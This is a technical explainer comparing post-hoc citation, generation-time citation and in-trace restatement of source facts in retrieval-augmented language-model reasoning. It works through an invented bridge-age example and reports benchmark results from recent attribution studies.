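# Citing source facts inside language-model reasoning, compared with adding citations afterwards

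## What a citation in a model's reasoning can and cannot show

A large language model writes text one token (a word or a piece of a word) at a time, and each token depends on all the text before it. If the model is given only a question, it answers from what it learned in training. Many systems also give it documents, usually through retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), in which a search program finds passages that look relevant and adds them to the model's input with the question. The documents and the question together are called the *context*. A citation links a statement in the output to one of the documents so that a reader can check it.

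Most current models also write at some length before they answer. This text is the *reasoning trace*, or chain of thought, and each claim or inference in it, usually a sentence, is a *step*. Developers can therefore attach citations to the finished answer or have the model repeat the facts it needs inside the trace, just before it draws a conclusion from them.

### The Varn Bridge

Here is a small invented case. Document 1 reads: "The Varn Bridge, designed by Ada Holm, opened in May 1931." Document 2 reads: "Ada Holm was born in August 1889." Document 3 is about a ferry terminal that opened in 1928. The question is how old the designer was when the bridge opened. The answer is 41, and it takes four steps:

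1. The bridge opened in May 1931.
2. Holm designed it.
3. Holm was born in August 1889.
4. So Holm was 41.

Steps 1 to 3 copy facts from the documents. Step 4 is an inference that takes slightly more than subtracting the years. Subtraction gives 42, but Holm was still 41 in May 1931 because Holm's birthday was three months away.

The number 41 appears in none of the documents. *Citation Failure* (2025) calls questions like this "intersection", where the answer combines several facts into a new one, and its example is also the time between two events. In an older example, from *Measuring Attribution in Natural Language Generation Models* (Rashkin, Nikolaev and colleagues, 2021), George Harrison was born on 25 February 1943 and his first solo album came out in November 1968, so he was 25 when it was released. A reader can't check such an answer by searching the cited page for it and has to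 redo the reasoning instead.

### What the model already knows

Ada Holm is invented, so no model can have memorised her birthday. A model may already have memorised a fact about a real person or bridge, in which case the documents are not its only possible source. *Memorised knowledge*, which papers call "parametric knowledge", is whatever the model learned in training and can state without the context.

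Models can often answer benchmark questions without the source documents. *Generating Leakage-Free Benchmarks for Robust RAG Evaluation* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash on questions from three standard benchmarks without giving them any documents. The models got between 31% and 82% right, depending on the model and the benchmark, although the benchmarks are meant to test reading across several documents. Replacing the names in the questions and documents with unfamiliar ones reduced GPT-5's no-document score on one benchmark, HotpotQA, from 50% to 1.4%.

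A model can also use memory to fill gaps in the documents it is given. Joren, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Sufficient Context*, found that the leading models of that time answered correctly 35% to 62% of the time when the documents did not contain enough to answer. Memorised answers explain only part of that, since the effect remained after the researchers removed the questions a model could answer without documents. A model can also give a memorised answer even when a document contradicts it. Jin, Xiao and colleagues (2026), in *REFACT*, tested Qwen3-4B, a small open model, on documents that deliberately contradict well-known facts. Before any extra training, the model gave the memorised answer in 16% to 21% of cases.

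Instructions can sometimes stop a model from answering from memory. *In RAG We Trust?* (2026) reports an experiment in which a model was told to answer only from the context and was given three true but off-topic passages per question. It abstained in all 147 runs, including on questions it could answer from memory. This is strong evidence that the model obeyed the instruction when the passages were useless. It is much weaker evidence about the more common situation in which a passage contains the answer and the model also knows it, because the output then looks the same whichever source supplied it.

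### Support, sufficiency and use

Suppose a system answers "41" and cites something. The citation raises three questions, and a good answer to one does not settle the other two.

A claim s is *supported* by a cited passage P if an ordinary reader would agree to the sentence "According to P, s". This is the standard test, from Rashkin and colleagues. For example, "According to Document 1, the Varn Bridge opened in May 1931" passes. Support depends only on the two texts, not on how the model arrived at the claim. A supported claim can still be false, as step 3 would be if Document 2 misprinted the birth year. The test also leaves room for judgement. In *Evaluating and Guarding Citation Faithfulness in Agentic Scientific Synthesis*, Goo, Kim and colleagues (2026) scored the same outputs with five automatic checkers, and the share of unsupported citations ranged from about 3% to about 18% depending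 on the checker.

A text is *sufficient for a step* when it and the steps already established are enough to draw that step's conclusion. Suppose a trace says, "Holm designed the bridge, which opened in May 1931 (Document 1), so she was 41." Document 1 supports both facts cited to it, and the conclusion is correct, but the document is not sufficient for the step because it doesn't give Holm's birth date. Adding "Holm was born in 1889" would still not be enough, because without the month she could have been either 41 or 42.

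The same idea applies to the answer as a whole. Cited text is *sufficient for the answer* when a reader who sees only the question and that text can reach the answer. Joren and colleagues defined a similar standard for the entire context, which is sufficient if its information yields some plausible answer to the question. Their definition can be used in a live system because it doesn't require knowing the correct answer in advance. The standard is strict. In one of their examples, "Bob's mother was born in New York" is not enough to conclude that Bob was born there. The context becomes sufficient if it adds that Bob's mother is Alice and that all of Alice's children were born in New York.

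A model *used* a source if the source influenced what the model wrote. In *Correctness is not Faithfulness in RAG Attributions*, Wallat, Heuss and colleagues (2024) illustrate the difference between support and use with the question of Germany's capital. A model that has memorised "Berlin" can write it down, look for a passage that agrees, and cite that passage. The citation is correct, and identical to the one the model would have produced if it had read the answer in the passage. Wallat and colleagues use the term *post-rationalisation* for citing a source that the model did not use to reach its answer.

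Citations can fail in crude ways. In *Attributable Post-Rationalization in RAG Citations*, Khan and Bhuyan (2026) describe a model that correctly named Heath Ledger as the Joker in *The Dark Knight* and cited the article on Ledger. They pasted four words of the model's own answer into a plot summary of a Batman television episode and asked again. The model gave the same answer but cited the plot summary instead.

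A model can also use a source that doesn't support its claim. For example, it might misread Document 3, take 1928 as the year the bridge opened, and cite Document 3 for that date. The citation still leads the reader to the source of the mistake, which a correct-looking citation to Document 1 would not do.

A correct final answer is weak evidence that the documents support each reasoning step. In *GRACE* (Pham, Le and Luu, 2026), people labeled every step in 437 reasoning traces written from documents. Of the traces with at least one step that the documents neither state nor entail, 49.5% still ended in the right answer. The study used traces on which automatic judges had disagreed, so the figure describes hard cases and should not be read as a general rate.

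The question that matters depends on the citation's purpose. A reader who only wants to know whether Holm was 41 can ignore how the model reached its answer and check whether the cited text supports it and is sufficient to establish it. To predict whether the answer will change when an archivist corrects Document 2, an engineer needs to know whether the model used that document.

### The trouble with "faithfulness"

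Papers call all three properties "faithfulness", and the words some of them add to the term don't make clear which property is meant. Goo and colleagues use "citation faithfulness" to mean support. Wallat and colleagues use the same term to mean both support and use, so the cited document must be in the context, support the statement, and have causally affected it. Pham and colleagues use "context faithfulness" to cover support and sufficiency, requiring each claim in a step to be either in the documents or validly deduced from them. They contrast this with "process faithfulness", which is whether the trace reflects how the model actually reached its decision.

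Then there is the literature on reasoning traces in general, where the documents may not come into it at all. Jia, Benton and Easley (2026), in *Faithfulness as Information Flow*, call a trace faithful when it meets three conditions. Write P for the prompt, C for the trace and A for the answer:

- sufficiency: the trace leaves little uncertainty about the answer, so the entropy H(A | C) is low;
- completeness: once the trace is known, the prompt adds almost nothing about the answer, so the mutual information I(P; A | C) is close to zero;
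- necessity: the answer depends causally on the trace, so altering the trace alters the answer.

Their "sufficiency" applies to the whole trace, whether or not it contains citations. A trace that says "Holm was 41" without any evidence would pass. They say explicitly that sufficiency does not show that the model relied on the trace; the necessity condition is meant to show that. Li, Sun and colleagues (2023), in *A Survey of Large Language Models Attribution*, use "sufficiency" in yet another sense, to mean that each reference directly supports its claim.

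Researchers still disagree about what faithful reasoning means. *Reasoning in Two Dimensions* (2026) sorts work on the subject by the scope of the claim, the kind of evidence and the objective of the method, and finds differences on all three. Faithfulness scores from different papers are therefore not comparable until someone has checked what each one measured. The terms *supported*, *sufficient* and *used* are clearer because each has one meaning.

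### One answer, cited three ways

A *post-hoc citation* comes from a separate pass. The model writes "Ada Holm was 41 when the bridge opened." Then a search program, or the model itself on a second run, looks for passages that fit the finished sentence and attaches them:

> Ada Holm was 41 when the bridge opened (Documents 1 and 2).

With a *generation-time citation*, the model writes the marker in the same pass as the sentence:

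> Ada Holm was 41 when the bridge opened (Documents 1 and 2).

The two outputs are the same, character for character. Only someone who knows how the system works can tell them apart.

An *in-trace restatement* looks different, because the source facts appear before the inference that rests on them:

> "The Varn Bridge, designed by Ada Holm, opened in May 1931" (Document 1). "Ada Holm was born in August 1889" (Document 2), so she had not yet had her 1931 birthday and was 41 when the bridge opened. Answer: 41.

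The order matters because the model writes from left to right. Menick, Trebacz and colleagues (2022), in *Teaching language models to support answers with verified quotes*, spelled this out for a system that wrote its answer first and a supporting quotation second, in one string:

P(answer, evidence | question, documents) = P(answer | question, documents) × P(evidence | answer, question, documents)

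The answer's own term does not contain the quotation. With a restatement in the trace, the model generates the two in the opposite order:

P(evidence, answer | question, documents) = P(evidence | question, documents) × P(answer | evidence, question, documents)

Now the evidence is among the things that the answer depends on, or at least can depend on. (As algebra, both lines are true of any joint distribution. What differs is which one the model follows as it writes.)

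Wallat and colleagues conclude that post-hoc citations are unfaithful by design, since the step that attaches them is independent of the step that produced the answer. Such a citation indeed can't show whether the model used the document, but the model may still have used it. If Documents 1 and 2 were in the context from the start, the model may well have read the dates there, and the later search may happen to find the same passages. A citation marker written during generation might carry some information about whether the model used the document, but it also comes after the model has written "41".

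Restating the facts first makes it possible for the model to reason from them, but doesn't guarantee that it will. *When Reasoning Traces Conflict with Evidence* (2026) offers some support for the practice, finding a larger gain when the model writes its trace from the correct evidence than when it gets that evidence only at answer time. But at step 4 the model still has the original documents in its input and memorised knowledge in its weights, and it can take the answer from either without using the restatement. Sadhu, Arora and Seth (2026), in *Cited but Not Consulted*, asked seven open models to reason about legal cases and name the statute, precedent or clause behind each verdict. The models named the correct one in 67% to 100% of their outputs. When the researchers substituted another authority, the verdict changed in 0% to 77% of cases, depending on the model and the task. Some of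 the unchanged verdicts are legitimate, because two authorities can lead to the same verdict, and naming a source is a weaker act than restating its content. Still, it takes an experiment to establish that a model used a source, because the source's presence in the trace doesn't prove it.

### Where the contrast comes from

Early work attached evidence to the answer. In 2021, Rashkin and colleagues supplied a test for whether a source supports a statement. In 2022, Menick and colleagues trained GopherCite, a 280-billion-parameter model, to follow each answer with a verbatim quotation, though they noted that they did not try to guarantee that the quotation was the reason for the answer. Later that year, *Attributed Question Answering* (Bohnet, Tran and colleagues, 2022) defined the task as returning an answer with a pointer to a supporting passage, and compared systems that retrieve before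 answering with systems that answer from memory and then search for support. *Generation-Time vs. Post-hoc Citation* (Saxena, Padia and colleagues, 2025) gave the two ways of adding citations to an answer their current names, generation-time and post-hoc citation. Over the same period, researchers also began to put evidence in the reasoning trace. Jin and colleagues describe two predecessors from 2025, LongFaith, which trains models on reasoning that contains citations, and CARE, which trains them to retrieve evidence from the context as they reason. Their own 2026 system, ReFact, trains a model to restate source facts only at the steps that need them. In *Attention Deficits in Language Models* (2026), the model writes its trace as a list of claims, each with the passages it cites. A separate *verifier* then labels every claim against the evidence, and a program derives the answer from the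 claims that pass.

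## Choosing when the citation is made

A source fact restated before the conclusion can inform the model's reasoning. A citation pass that runs after the answer is too late to do that, though it can still find evidence for a claim, correct the claim or delete it.

### Citing after the answer

Gao, Dai and colleagues (2022), in *RARR*, built an early system that does the whole post-hoc job. It takes a draft from any language model and works through five steps:

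1. A language model reads the draft and writes questions that cover its claims.
2. For each question, Google Search returns five web pages. The system cuts them into four-sentence snippets and keeps the most relevant one.
3. The model states how the draft answers the question and how the snippet answers it, then decides whether the two agree.
4. If they disagree, the model edits the draft as lightly as it can to match the snippet. The system throws out very large edits.
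5. The system attaches up to five snippets as evidence.

Step 1 uses neutral questions because searching for the draft's own sentences tends to turn up pages that agree with the draft. One draft claimed that California produces the most peaches, and a search for that sentence found an article with the same claim. Searching for "Which state produces the most peaches?" instead led to a newer article that put South Carolina first.

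Human judges found that the evidence fully supported 35% of sentences in factual answers by PaLM, a Google model, before editing and 43% afterwards. The edits preserved the draft's intent in 90% of cases. An older editor, EFEC, reached 48% but preserved the intent in only 16% of cases, often because it condensed a whole passage into one sentence. A high support score alone doesn't show that an editor works well, because, as Gao and colleagues point out, an editor could score 100% by replacing the answer with a retrieved document.

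More than half of the sentences still lacked full support after editing. One reason is that RARR tends to keep claims it finds no evidence for, so a developer who wants them removed has to add a rule. Work on this design has continued, and *Decomposing and Revising What Language Models Generate* (2025) still uses RARR as a baseline.

A post-hoc system can also find sources by looking inside the model. As a model writes each token, components called attention heads assign weights to the earlier tokens, and these weights determine how much each earlier token contributes. *Reading Citations from Attention* describes a way to turn the weights into citations. The researchers ran a model on 200 sample documents and picked the head that most reliably pointed to the sentence supporting what the model was writing. When the model later answers new questions, without any instruction to cite, a program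 records that head's weights.

For each clause i of the answer, the program adds up the attention that falls on each source sentence j. This gives a share A(i, j), and the program computes

score(i, j) = A(i, j) − H(i) / log M

Here M is the number of source sentences and H(i) is the entropy of the clause's shares, a measure of how spread out they are. The second term is 0 if all the attention falls on one sentence and 1 if it is spread evenly across all of them. The program cites a sentence if its score is above −0.7 and its share is more than half of the largest share.

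In a context of 100 sentences, if a clause puts half of its attention on each of two sentences, both score about 0.35 and the program cites both. The clause giving Ada Holm's age would need two citations like this. If the clause spreads its attention evenly across all 100 sentences, each scores −0.99 and the program cites none.

Attention-based citation worked well on LongBench-Cite, a benchmark of questions about long documents. Across four small open models, it scored 83 to 86 on citation F1, which combines how well the citations cover the answer's statements with how many of the citations are relevant. Matching finished sentences to similar source sentences scored 66 to 68. LongCite-8B, a model trained to write citations, scored 72 with its own markers and 86 when the program chose citations from its attention instead.

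A model's attention can point to better evidence than the citation it writes. The researchers make the stronger claim that their method records the evidence the model used. Their benchmark doesn't test this, because GPT-4o judged only whether the cited sentences supported the answer. The method also needs access to the model's internals, which rules out most commercial models.

### Citing while the model writes

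The simplest generation-time method is to number the documents or sentences in the context and tell the model to end each factual sentence with the matching number. Weaker models do this badly. In the same LongBench-Cite tests, Qwen2.5-7B had a citation F1 of 23 and GPT-4o had 66 when given this instruction and one worked example.

Software can enforce the format. Yeginbergen, Wührl and colleagues (2026), in *Explicit Evidence Grounding via Structured Inline Citation Generation*, want every claim to come with a document identifier and a verbatim quotation. Their system, FullCite, has three versions:

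- *Prompting* only asks for the format.
- *Constrained decoding* limits which token the model may write next. Once the model has opened a quotation, it can write only tokens that continue a passage in the document.
- *Span alignment* lets the model write freely, then replaces an inexact quotation with the closest passage from the document it named, provided enough of the words overlap.

The paper calls span alignment "posthoc", but the model has chosen the document and written a quotation along with the claim before alignment begins. Alignment repairs a citation made during generation, which is much easier than finding a source for an uncited sentence.

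A marker can also affect the sentences after it, though not the one it supports. An ordinary marker such as "[2]" carries little information about document 2. *C2-Cite* (Yu, Bai and colleagues, 2026) replaces the marker's internal representation with an average of the document's token representations, and trains the model to attend to it in later text. The paper reports average gains over the best earlier system of 5.8% in citation quality and 17.4% in response correctness.

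### Restating the evidence first

Two methods from 2024 prompted the model to set out evidence before answering. In one of them, *CoTAR* (Berchansky, Fleischer and colleagues, 2024), the model first listed the relevant spans or summarised what each passage contributed. With GPT-4, average citation quality rose from 77.8 to 81.9 when the answer had to quote exact spans, and from 75.8 to 79.1 when it had to cite at sentence level. Citation quality fell slightly when the answer only had to cite whole passages. Answer quality barely changed, apart from a gain of 2.6 points at sentence level.

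One of their examples, from a fine-tuned Mistral-7B, shows the benefit. Without the listing step, the model gave three meanings of the abbreviation "GPI", each from a different passage. With it, the model gave only the expected answer, "general paralysis of the insane".

Ji, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Chain-of-Thought Improves Text Generation with Citations in Large Language Models*, went further towards citing sources during reasoning. They prompt the model to judge which documents are relevant, write a cited statement from each, merge duplicates and arrange the resulting statements into an answer. In a second pass, they prompt the same model to add a citation to any sentence that lacks one.

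The researchers tested the two parts separately. For LLaMA-2-70B on ASQA, a set of ambiguous factual questions, the results were:

| Method | Answer correctness | Citation recall | Citation precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 38.8 | 63.7 | 58.1 |
| Second pass only | 39.6 | 63.3 | 58.9 |
| Cited statements first | 42.6 | 69.1 | 67.9 |
| Both | 43.9 | 70.2 | 69.8 |

Most of the gain came from writing the cited statements first. The second pass had few citations to add, because at most 4.5% of the statements on ASQA lacked one, and it sometimes did harm. When a model had written that it couldn't answer from the documents, the second pass tended to cite every document anyway. In another case, the draft broke off at "Therefore, the answer is that", and the second pass added the missing answer, 34 state parks in Virginia, with three citations for it.

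Both methods gather the evidence in one block before the answer, whereas ReFact and CARE bring it in during the reasoning.

### What a later pass cannot fix

Gao and colleagues give an example in which correcting a fact breaks the reasoning. The question was whether Homer Simpson needs two hands to count to five on his fingers. In the draft, he had five fingers on each hand and so needed only one hand. RARR found a page about four-fingered cartoon characters and changed "5" to "4" but left the conclusion alone. According to the revised text, someone with four fingers on each hand could therefore count to five on one hand.

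The same thing could happen with the Varn Bridge. Suppose a draft reads, "Holm was born in August 1899, so she was 31 when the bridge opened in May 1931." A post-hoc pass finds Document 2, corrects the birth year to 1889 and attaches a citation. Both dates now have support, but the age is still wrong by ten years. If the model had copied "August 1889" from the document first, it would at least have had the right year when it worked out the age.

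If a fact is corrected after the model has finished reasoning, a developer can discard everything after that fact and have the model write it again. The corrected fact then comes before the new reasoning, which can use it. Editing alone may not improve the answer. On drafts that contained chains of reasoning, the editing system RARR raised the share of supported sentences from 24.5% to 31.5%, but the accuracy of the final yes/no answers fell for every editor tested, by up to 2.6 points.

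A second problem with post-hoc citation is that some reasoning steps have no passage to match. In *Multimodal Fact-Level Attribution for Verifiable Reasoning*, Wan, Wang and colleagues (2026) asked models questions about videos and required citations to particular segments of the picture or sound. On WorldSense, where most questions are about recognising what happens, adding citations afterwards raised Gemini 3 Pro's overall citation score from 51.7 to 65.2. On Video-MMMU, which needs more reasoning, citation quality for the three Gemini models was 17 to 24 points lower with the post-hoc method than with generation-time citing. The researchers observed that the post-hoc pass tended to attach abstract reasoning steps to random segments.

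The sentence "So Holm was 41" could easily lead to the same mistake, because it resembles Document 1 and Document 2 about equally and follows from neither alone. A post-hoc pass needs to be able to mark a sentence as an inference and leave it uncited, or cite the facts it rests on.

### Which method produces better citations

Saxena and colleagues compared post-hoc and generation-time citation directly. They used Llama-3.1-8B, a small open model, for seven of their eight methods. Their four datasets were ALCE (questions over short passages), LongBench-Cite (long documents), REASONS (citations in scientific papers) and FEVER (checking single factual claims). *Correctness* here is the harmonic mean of citation precision and recall, and *coverage* is the share of the reference citations that appear in the response.

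The table gives correctness, then coverage, as percentages. "Basic" methods add a search step to a simple prompt. The "advanced" generation-time method comes from Ji and colleagues, and the advanced post-hoc method repeatedly searches for evidence and checks it.

| Dataset | Generation-time, basic | Post-hoc, basic | Generation-time, advanced | Post-hoc, advanced |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ALCE | 32 / 34 | 34 / 62 | 21 / 37 | 42 / 75 |
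| LongBench-Cite | 17 / 58 | 9 / 78 | 12 / 65 | 12 / 78 |
| REASONS | 28 / 80 | 27 / 81 | 27 / 97 | 26 / 99 |
| FEVER | 77 / 70 | 67 / 75 | 94 / 27 | 77 / 74 |

(The paper's text puts the last correctness figure at 75%.)

On ALCE, the advanced post-hoc method scored about twice as high as its generation-time counterpart on both measures, and took 6 seconds per question instead of 17. On FEVER, generation-time citations were more often correct but had far lower coverage. Two annotators from a university library checked samples of the output. On average across all methods and datasets, they found that the cited sources backed every claim in 78% of post-hoc answers and 69% of generation-time answers. Invented or out-of-set citations were common in both groups, at 37% and 41% respectively.

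Saxena and colleagues recommend post-hoc citation as the default for high-stakes uses, with generation-time citation for tasks such as strict claim checking. The evidence for this recommendation is weaker than it appears from the ALCE and human results. With the basic methods, generation-time citation had higher correctness on three of the four datasets, so much of the ALCE gap probably comes from the particular advanced methods rather than from timing. Adding a search step mattered more than either the method or the timing, raising generation-time correctness on FEVER from 27% to 77%.

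Some of the numbers are also hard to interpret. The paper defines recall and coverage almost identically, yet the advanced generation-time method has 88% recall and 27% coverage on FEVER. The simplest post-hoc method, a prompt with no search, scored 88% correctness on ALCE, more than double the advanced one's score. In the sample prompt for that simple method, the model is told to give the answer and the citations in a single reply, so it is debatable whether the method counts as post-hoc.

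The study can't show whether it is better to add citations afterwards or to restate source facts in the reasoning trace, because none of its conditions tests restatement alone. The method from Ji and colleagues comes closest, but it combines early cited statements, markers in the answer and a later pass for missing citations. The study also didn't measure whether the model used what it cited.

Yeginbergen and colleagues add a stricter test by checking whether the citation identifies the right passage within a document. Their post-hoc baseline has a model write an answer and then searches the supplied documents for matching sentences. On ASQA it beat every other method, with an F1 of 94 for documents and 75 for passages, but the questions came with only 1.6 documents on average, so there were few to choose from. On BioASQ, which supplies five biomedical documents per question, its passage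 score was 17, compared with 24 for span alignment with Qwen3-8B and 44 for ReClaim, an earlier system with models trained for the task.

Enforcing the format helped some models more than others. For Qwen3-8B on ASQA, the passage score was 13 with prompting, 55 with constrained decoding and 62 with span alignment. For Gemma-3-12B on BioASQ, prompting scored 29 and the other two methods each scored 21. Even with enforcement, around 40% of attempts on ASQA had no valid citation after three retries, and the system then returned a fixed message that it couldn't answer.

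### Does having to cite make the answer worse?

A post-hoc pass that only attaches citations leaves the answer unchanged. With the other placements, the model has to cite sources while it works on the question, and it might do both tasks worse.

Wan and colleagues tested eight models on 100 questions from each of their two datasets, with and without an instruction to cite. They conclude that citing slightly lowers accuracy on recognition questions (a "reasoning tax") and often helps with harder reasoning. Their results only weakly support that split. With the instruction, five of the eight models lost accuracy on the recognition questions and four on the reasoning questions. Average accuracy rose by 0.3 points on the recognition questions and fell by 0.2 on the reasoning questions. Changes for individual models were larger, ranging from a 9-point gain to a 6-point loss, but with 100 questions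 per dataset, even these could be partly chance.

Text-only results also depend on the model. In *Reading Citations from Attention*, an instruction to cite lowered GPT-4o's answer score from 78 to 69 and Llama-3.1-8B's from 60 to 52. The newer DeepSeek-V4-Flash lost only 1.5 points, Qwen3-8B gained one, and LongCite-8B, which was trained on the format, gained four. This suggests that scores may drop largely because the format is unfamiliar, but the comparison covers only five models.

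Stricter structure seems to hurt answers more. Wan and colleagues also had a model plan its reasoning as a program whose steps must each match the evidence. This raised the citation score by 9.6 points on average but lowered accuracy by 7.4. Yeginbergen and colleagues found something similar for yes/no questions on ExpertQA, a set of questions written by specialists. The score was 49 without citations, 61 with prompting, 48 with span alignment and 39 with constrained decoding. That comparison unfairly favors prompting, because the prompted model often skipped the citation. On BioASQ's short factual questions, span alignment and constrained decoding both beat prompting.

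Developers can measure how a citation requirement affects answers by running the same questions with and without it on the model they plan to use, and scoring the answers separately from the citations. This test is needed because there is no general figure for the penalty.

### When the user cannot see the trace

Evidence restated in the trace helps readers only if they can see it. Applications may show the full trace, a summary or nothing, and model providers differ in how much of the trace they pass on to developers. Providers can change these policies, so developers may need to check the current documentation for their model.

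A summary of the reasoning is a poor substitute for the full trace when checking citations. It might reduce "Ada Holm was born in August 1889" (Document 2) to "checked the designer's age", which omits the quotation, the document number and the month that decides the answer. If users see only a summary or nothing, the answer itself needs citations, even if the hidden trace quotes the sources carefully.

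The developer may face the same limit. A program can compare every quotation in a trace with the documents, but only if it receives the full trace. The developer can instead ask for the evidence in a short section of the visible output before the conclusion, as in the prompts from Berchansky and colleagues. The quotations then still precede the answer, and both the program and the reader can check them. However, the model may already have settled on an answer in its hidden trace, and the visible evidence would then come too late to inform it.

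### Matching the placement to the purpose

Adding citations afterwards is the obvious choice for text that already exists, whether a person or a model wrote it, and for models whose prompts the developer can't change. It also suits answers that closely follow a sentence in the source documents, such as the date a bridge opened. The citation step should search with neutral questions and be able to report that it found no support.

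Generation-time citation suits short factual answers that must appear quickly with their sources, since it needs no second pass. If readers expect exact quotations, span alignment is a sensible first thing to try because it fixes small copying errors without restricting the model as it writes. If the developer can read the model's attention, using it to identify sources may give better citations than the model's own markers without changing the answer.

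When an answer combines facts, as Holm's age does, restating the facts first lets the model work from them. Results from Ji and colleagues suggest that this can improve answers as well as citations, but it uses extra tokens.

These placements combine well. The model can quote the two dates in its trace, work out the age and write "Ada Holm was 41 when the bridge opened (Documents 1 and 2)". A later pass then checks that the quotations match the documents and that the dates give the stated age. If it finds an error in a date, it should have the model redo the calculation, because a corrected citation next to the old answer would be worse than no citation.

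## Deciding which reasoning steps need a source

A workable rule for which reasoning steps need a source has to depend on what each step does. Telling a model to cite its sources as it reasons doesn't tell it how to handle an inference such as "So Holm was 41", which no passage states directly. Exempting all reasoning from citation would avoid ill-fitting citations, but the model could then use a memorised birth year that looks like part of the reasoning.

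### Sorting steps by what they do

Jacovi, Bitton and colleagues (2024), in *A Chain-of-Thought Is as Strong as Its Weakest Link*, set out a procedure for this. They built REVEAL, a dataset of reasoning traces in which people labeled every step by answering three questions:

1. Is the step relevant to the question? An irrelevant step doesn't count against the reasoning.
2. What type of step is it? An *attribution step* brings in knowledge that someone should check against an outside source. A *logical step* infers something from earlier steps. A few steps do both.
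3. Does it pass the test for its type? An attribution step passes if everything in it is correct according to the source. A logical step passes if it follows from the steps before it.

A reasoning step that both states facts and draws an inference has to pass two tests. Annotators check the logic assuming that the facts are right, and check the facts assuming that the inference is valid.

One of their examples shows why this helps. A trace gives the population of Texas as 39.53 million and that of California as 39.24 million, then concludes that Texas has more people. The conclusion follows from the two figures, so that step passes. The Texas figure is wrong, but that error is in the first step, and only checking that step against a source will reveal it.

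REVEAL's main set has 1,002 answers with 3,360 steps, written by three older models (GPT-3, Flan-PaLM and Flan-UL2). Annotators labeled 1,979 steps as bringing in knowledge and 1,250 as inferences. Only 200 answers were correct throughout. Factual problems were more common than logical ones, with 77% of the answers containing at least one step that the evidence didn't fully support and 18.5% containing a faulty inference. The models wrote without any documents, and the researchers looked for evidence in Wikipedia afterwards, so these rates don't show how a current model performs with the documents in its context.

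Only about 1% of steps were of both types, probably because the traces consist of short, simple sentences. Jacovi and colleagues point out that sentences combining several facts, or a fact and an inference, would be harder to check.

### How far people agree

Five annotators judged most of the steps. The researchers measured agreement with Krippendorff's alpha:

α = 1 − (observed disagreement / disagreement expected by chance)

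Alpha is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for chance-level agreement. It was 0.49 for attribution steps and 0.46 for logical steps, so the annotators disagreed about half as much as they would have by labeling at random.

The researchers set aside 18% of the answers because, on at least one step, no three annotators chose the same label. For attribution steps, the most common causes of disagreement were uncertainty about how much world knowledge or general inference a reader may add to the evidence (26% of cases) and about where one label ends and another begins (24%). For logical steps, the main causes were calculations and units (42%) and unclear references (31%).

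The researchers examined 40 steps that annotators had marked as unsupported. Nineteen were false. Another 13 were true and had relevant evidence, but the reader again needed world knowledge, such as which football teams play in Spain's La Liga.

People seem to find it much easier to say where a sentence came from. Xu, Qi and colleagues (2025), in *CiteEval*, asked annotators to do this for each sentence of an answer, and their agreement (alpha) was 0.98. The annotators traced 87% of sentences to the retrieved passages, 9.3% to earlier sentences of the answer, 3.1% to the model's own knowledge and 0.6% to the user's question. These answers were easier to label than a free-form reasoning trace, because the prompt had told the models to answer only from the passages.

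A sharp rule for which kinds of step need a source is therefore probably possible, but a sharp rule for whether a given source is enough looks much less realistic. A team that scores its system on whether sources are sufficient should collect several labels for each step and report disputed steps separately, since one annotator's verdict on a borderline step is weak evidence.

Automatic verifiers had a similar weakness. Jacovi and colleagues scored them by macro-F1, which averages the F1 scores for each label so that rare labels count as much as common ones. A fairly small model trained to decide whether one text implies another scored 88 at judging whether a paragraph supported a step, the best result in the study, but 47 at judging whether a step followed from earlier ones. Google's PaLM 2 scored highest on that second task, with 78. All the prompted models tended to call inferences correct.

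Verifiers scored lowest on sorting steps by type, where the best reached 64. That score may understate their accuracy, because the three labels are weighted equally even though "both" applies to only 1% of steps. A verifier that missed every "both" step but labelled all the others correctly would score only about 66.

Sorting the steps still helped. PaLM 2 scored 62 when it judged whole answers at once, and 76 when it judged each step's relevance, type, support and logic and the researchers combined the verdicts. Both the verifiers and the models that wrote the traces are dated, but developers can still use the method with newer models.

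### Three rules for when to cite

*Aligning Large Language Model Behavior with Human Citation Preferences* (2026) notes that research on citations mostly examines whether a source fits a given sentence, and rarely which sentences should have a source. Prompt writers have to decide which sentences need one. OpenAI's *citation formatting* guide for developers lists telling the model when to cite as a core element of a citation system. Published prompts and products take at least three approaches to this decision.

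The broadest rule is to cite everything the documents can support. Xu and colleagues told their models to cite passages "for any factual claim", with one to three citations per sentence. Anthropic, which develops Claude, describes its citation feature in similarly broad terms, as covering claims "inferred from" the source documents. Under a rule like this, "Holm was 41" would have citations to both Document 1 and Document 2.

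*FaithMed* (Zhang, Sun and colleagues, 2026) sets a narrower rule for small models trained to search for medical evidence and reason from it. Whenever a model uses a fact from its search results in its reasoning trace, it must cite the result at that point. If the results are irrelevant, it must cite nothing, and it must never invent an identifier.

Under the third rule, the model must cite its references at the end of each step unless the step is a deduction from previous steps. It may not use any information from outside the references. Pham and colleagues used this rule to generate the traces for their benchmark, GRACE.

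All three rules call for citations on the first three Varn Bridge steps. They differ on less tidy cases. (For Xu and colleagues, the table gives the rules they used for scoring, which are more detailed than their prompt.)

| Kind of step | Xu and colleagues | Zhang and colleagues | Pham and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Document fact and inference together | Needs a citation | Cite the retrieved fact | Needs a citation |
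| Common knowledge | Not scored | No citation | Not allowed unless the references contain it |
| Fact given in the question | Not scored | No rule, except in calculations | No rule |
| Arithmetic on earlier steps | Not scored | Cite the inputs | Citation optional |
| "The documents don't say" | Not scored if it is the whole answer | No citation if the results are irrelevant | No rule |

A reasoning step can mix supported and unsupported claims. Xu and colleagues give the example of a sentence contrasting two network devices, a hub and a switch, where a retrieved passage supports only the claim about the hub. Citing the passage makes the whole sentence look supported, while leaving the citation out makes the whole sentence look unsupported. They conclude that such a sentence can't earn the top rating whatever it cites. The simplest remedy is to split it into two sentences, which adds little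 length to a reasoning trace.

The most serious disagreement is over common knowledge. In one GRACE trace, the question was which airport serves the city where a footballer's team is based. The model wrote that the club is in Bromma, a district of Stockholm. That is true, but it isn't in any of the references, and the annotators marked the step as unfaithful to them. Under a rule that exempts widely known facts, the same step might pass. The stricter verdict makes more sense here because the answer depends on that fact. The model could keep the fact and label it as background knowledge, so that readers know the documents don't cover it. A fact that nobody would dispute, such as August coming after May, doesn't need a label.

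Zhang and colleagues tell the model to cite "formula inputs" in medical calculations and not to invent identifiers. The required identifiers can point only to search results, but inputs such as a patient's height and weight often come from the question. For those inputs, the model has to break one of these rules. Giving the question its own identifier would remove the conflict.

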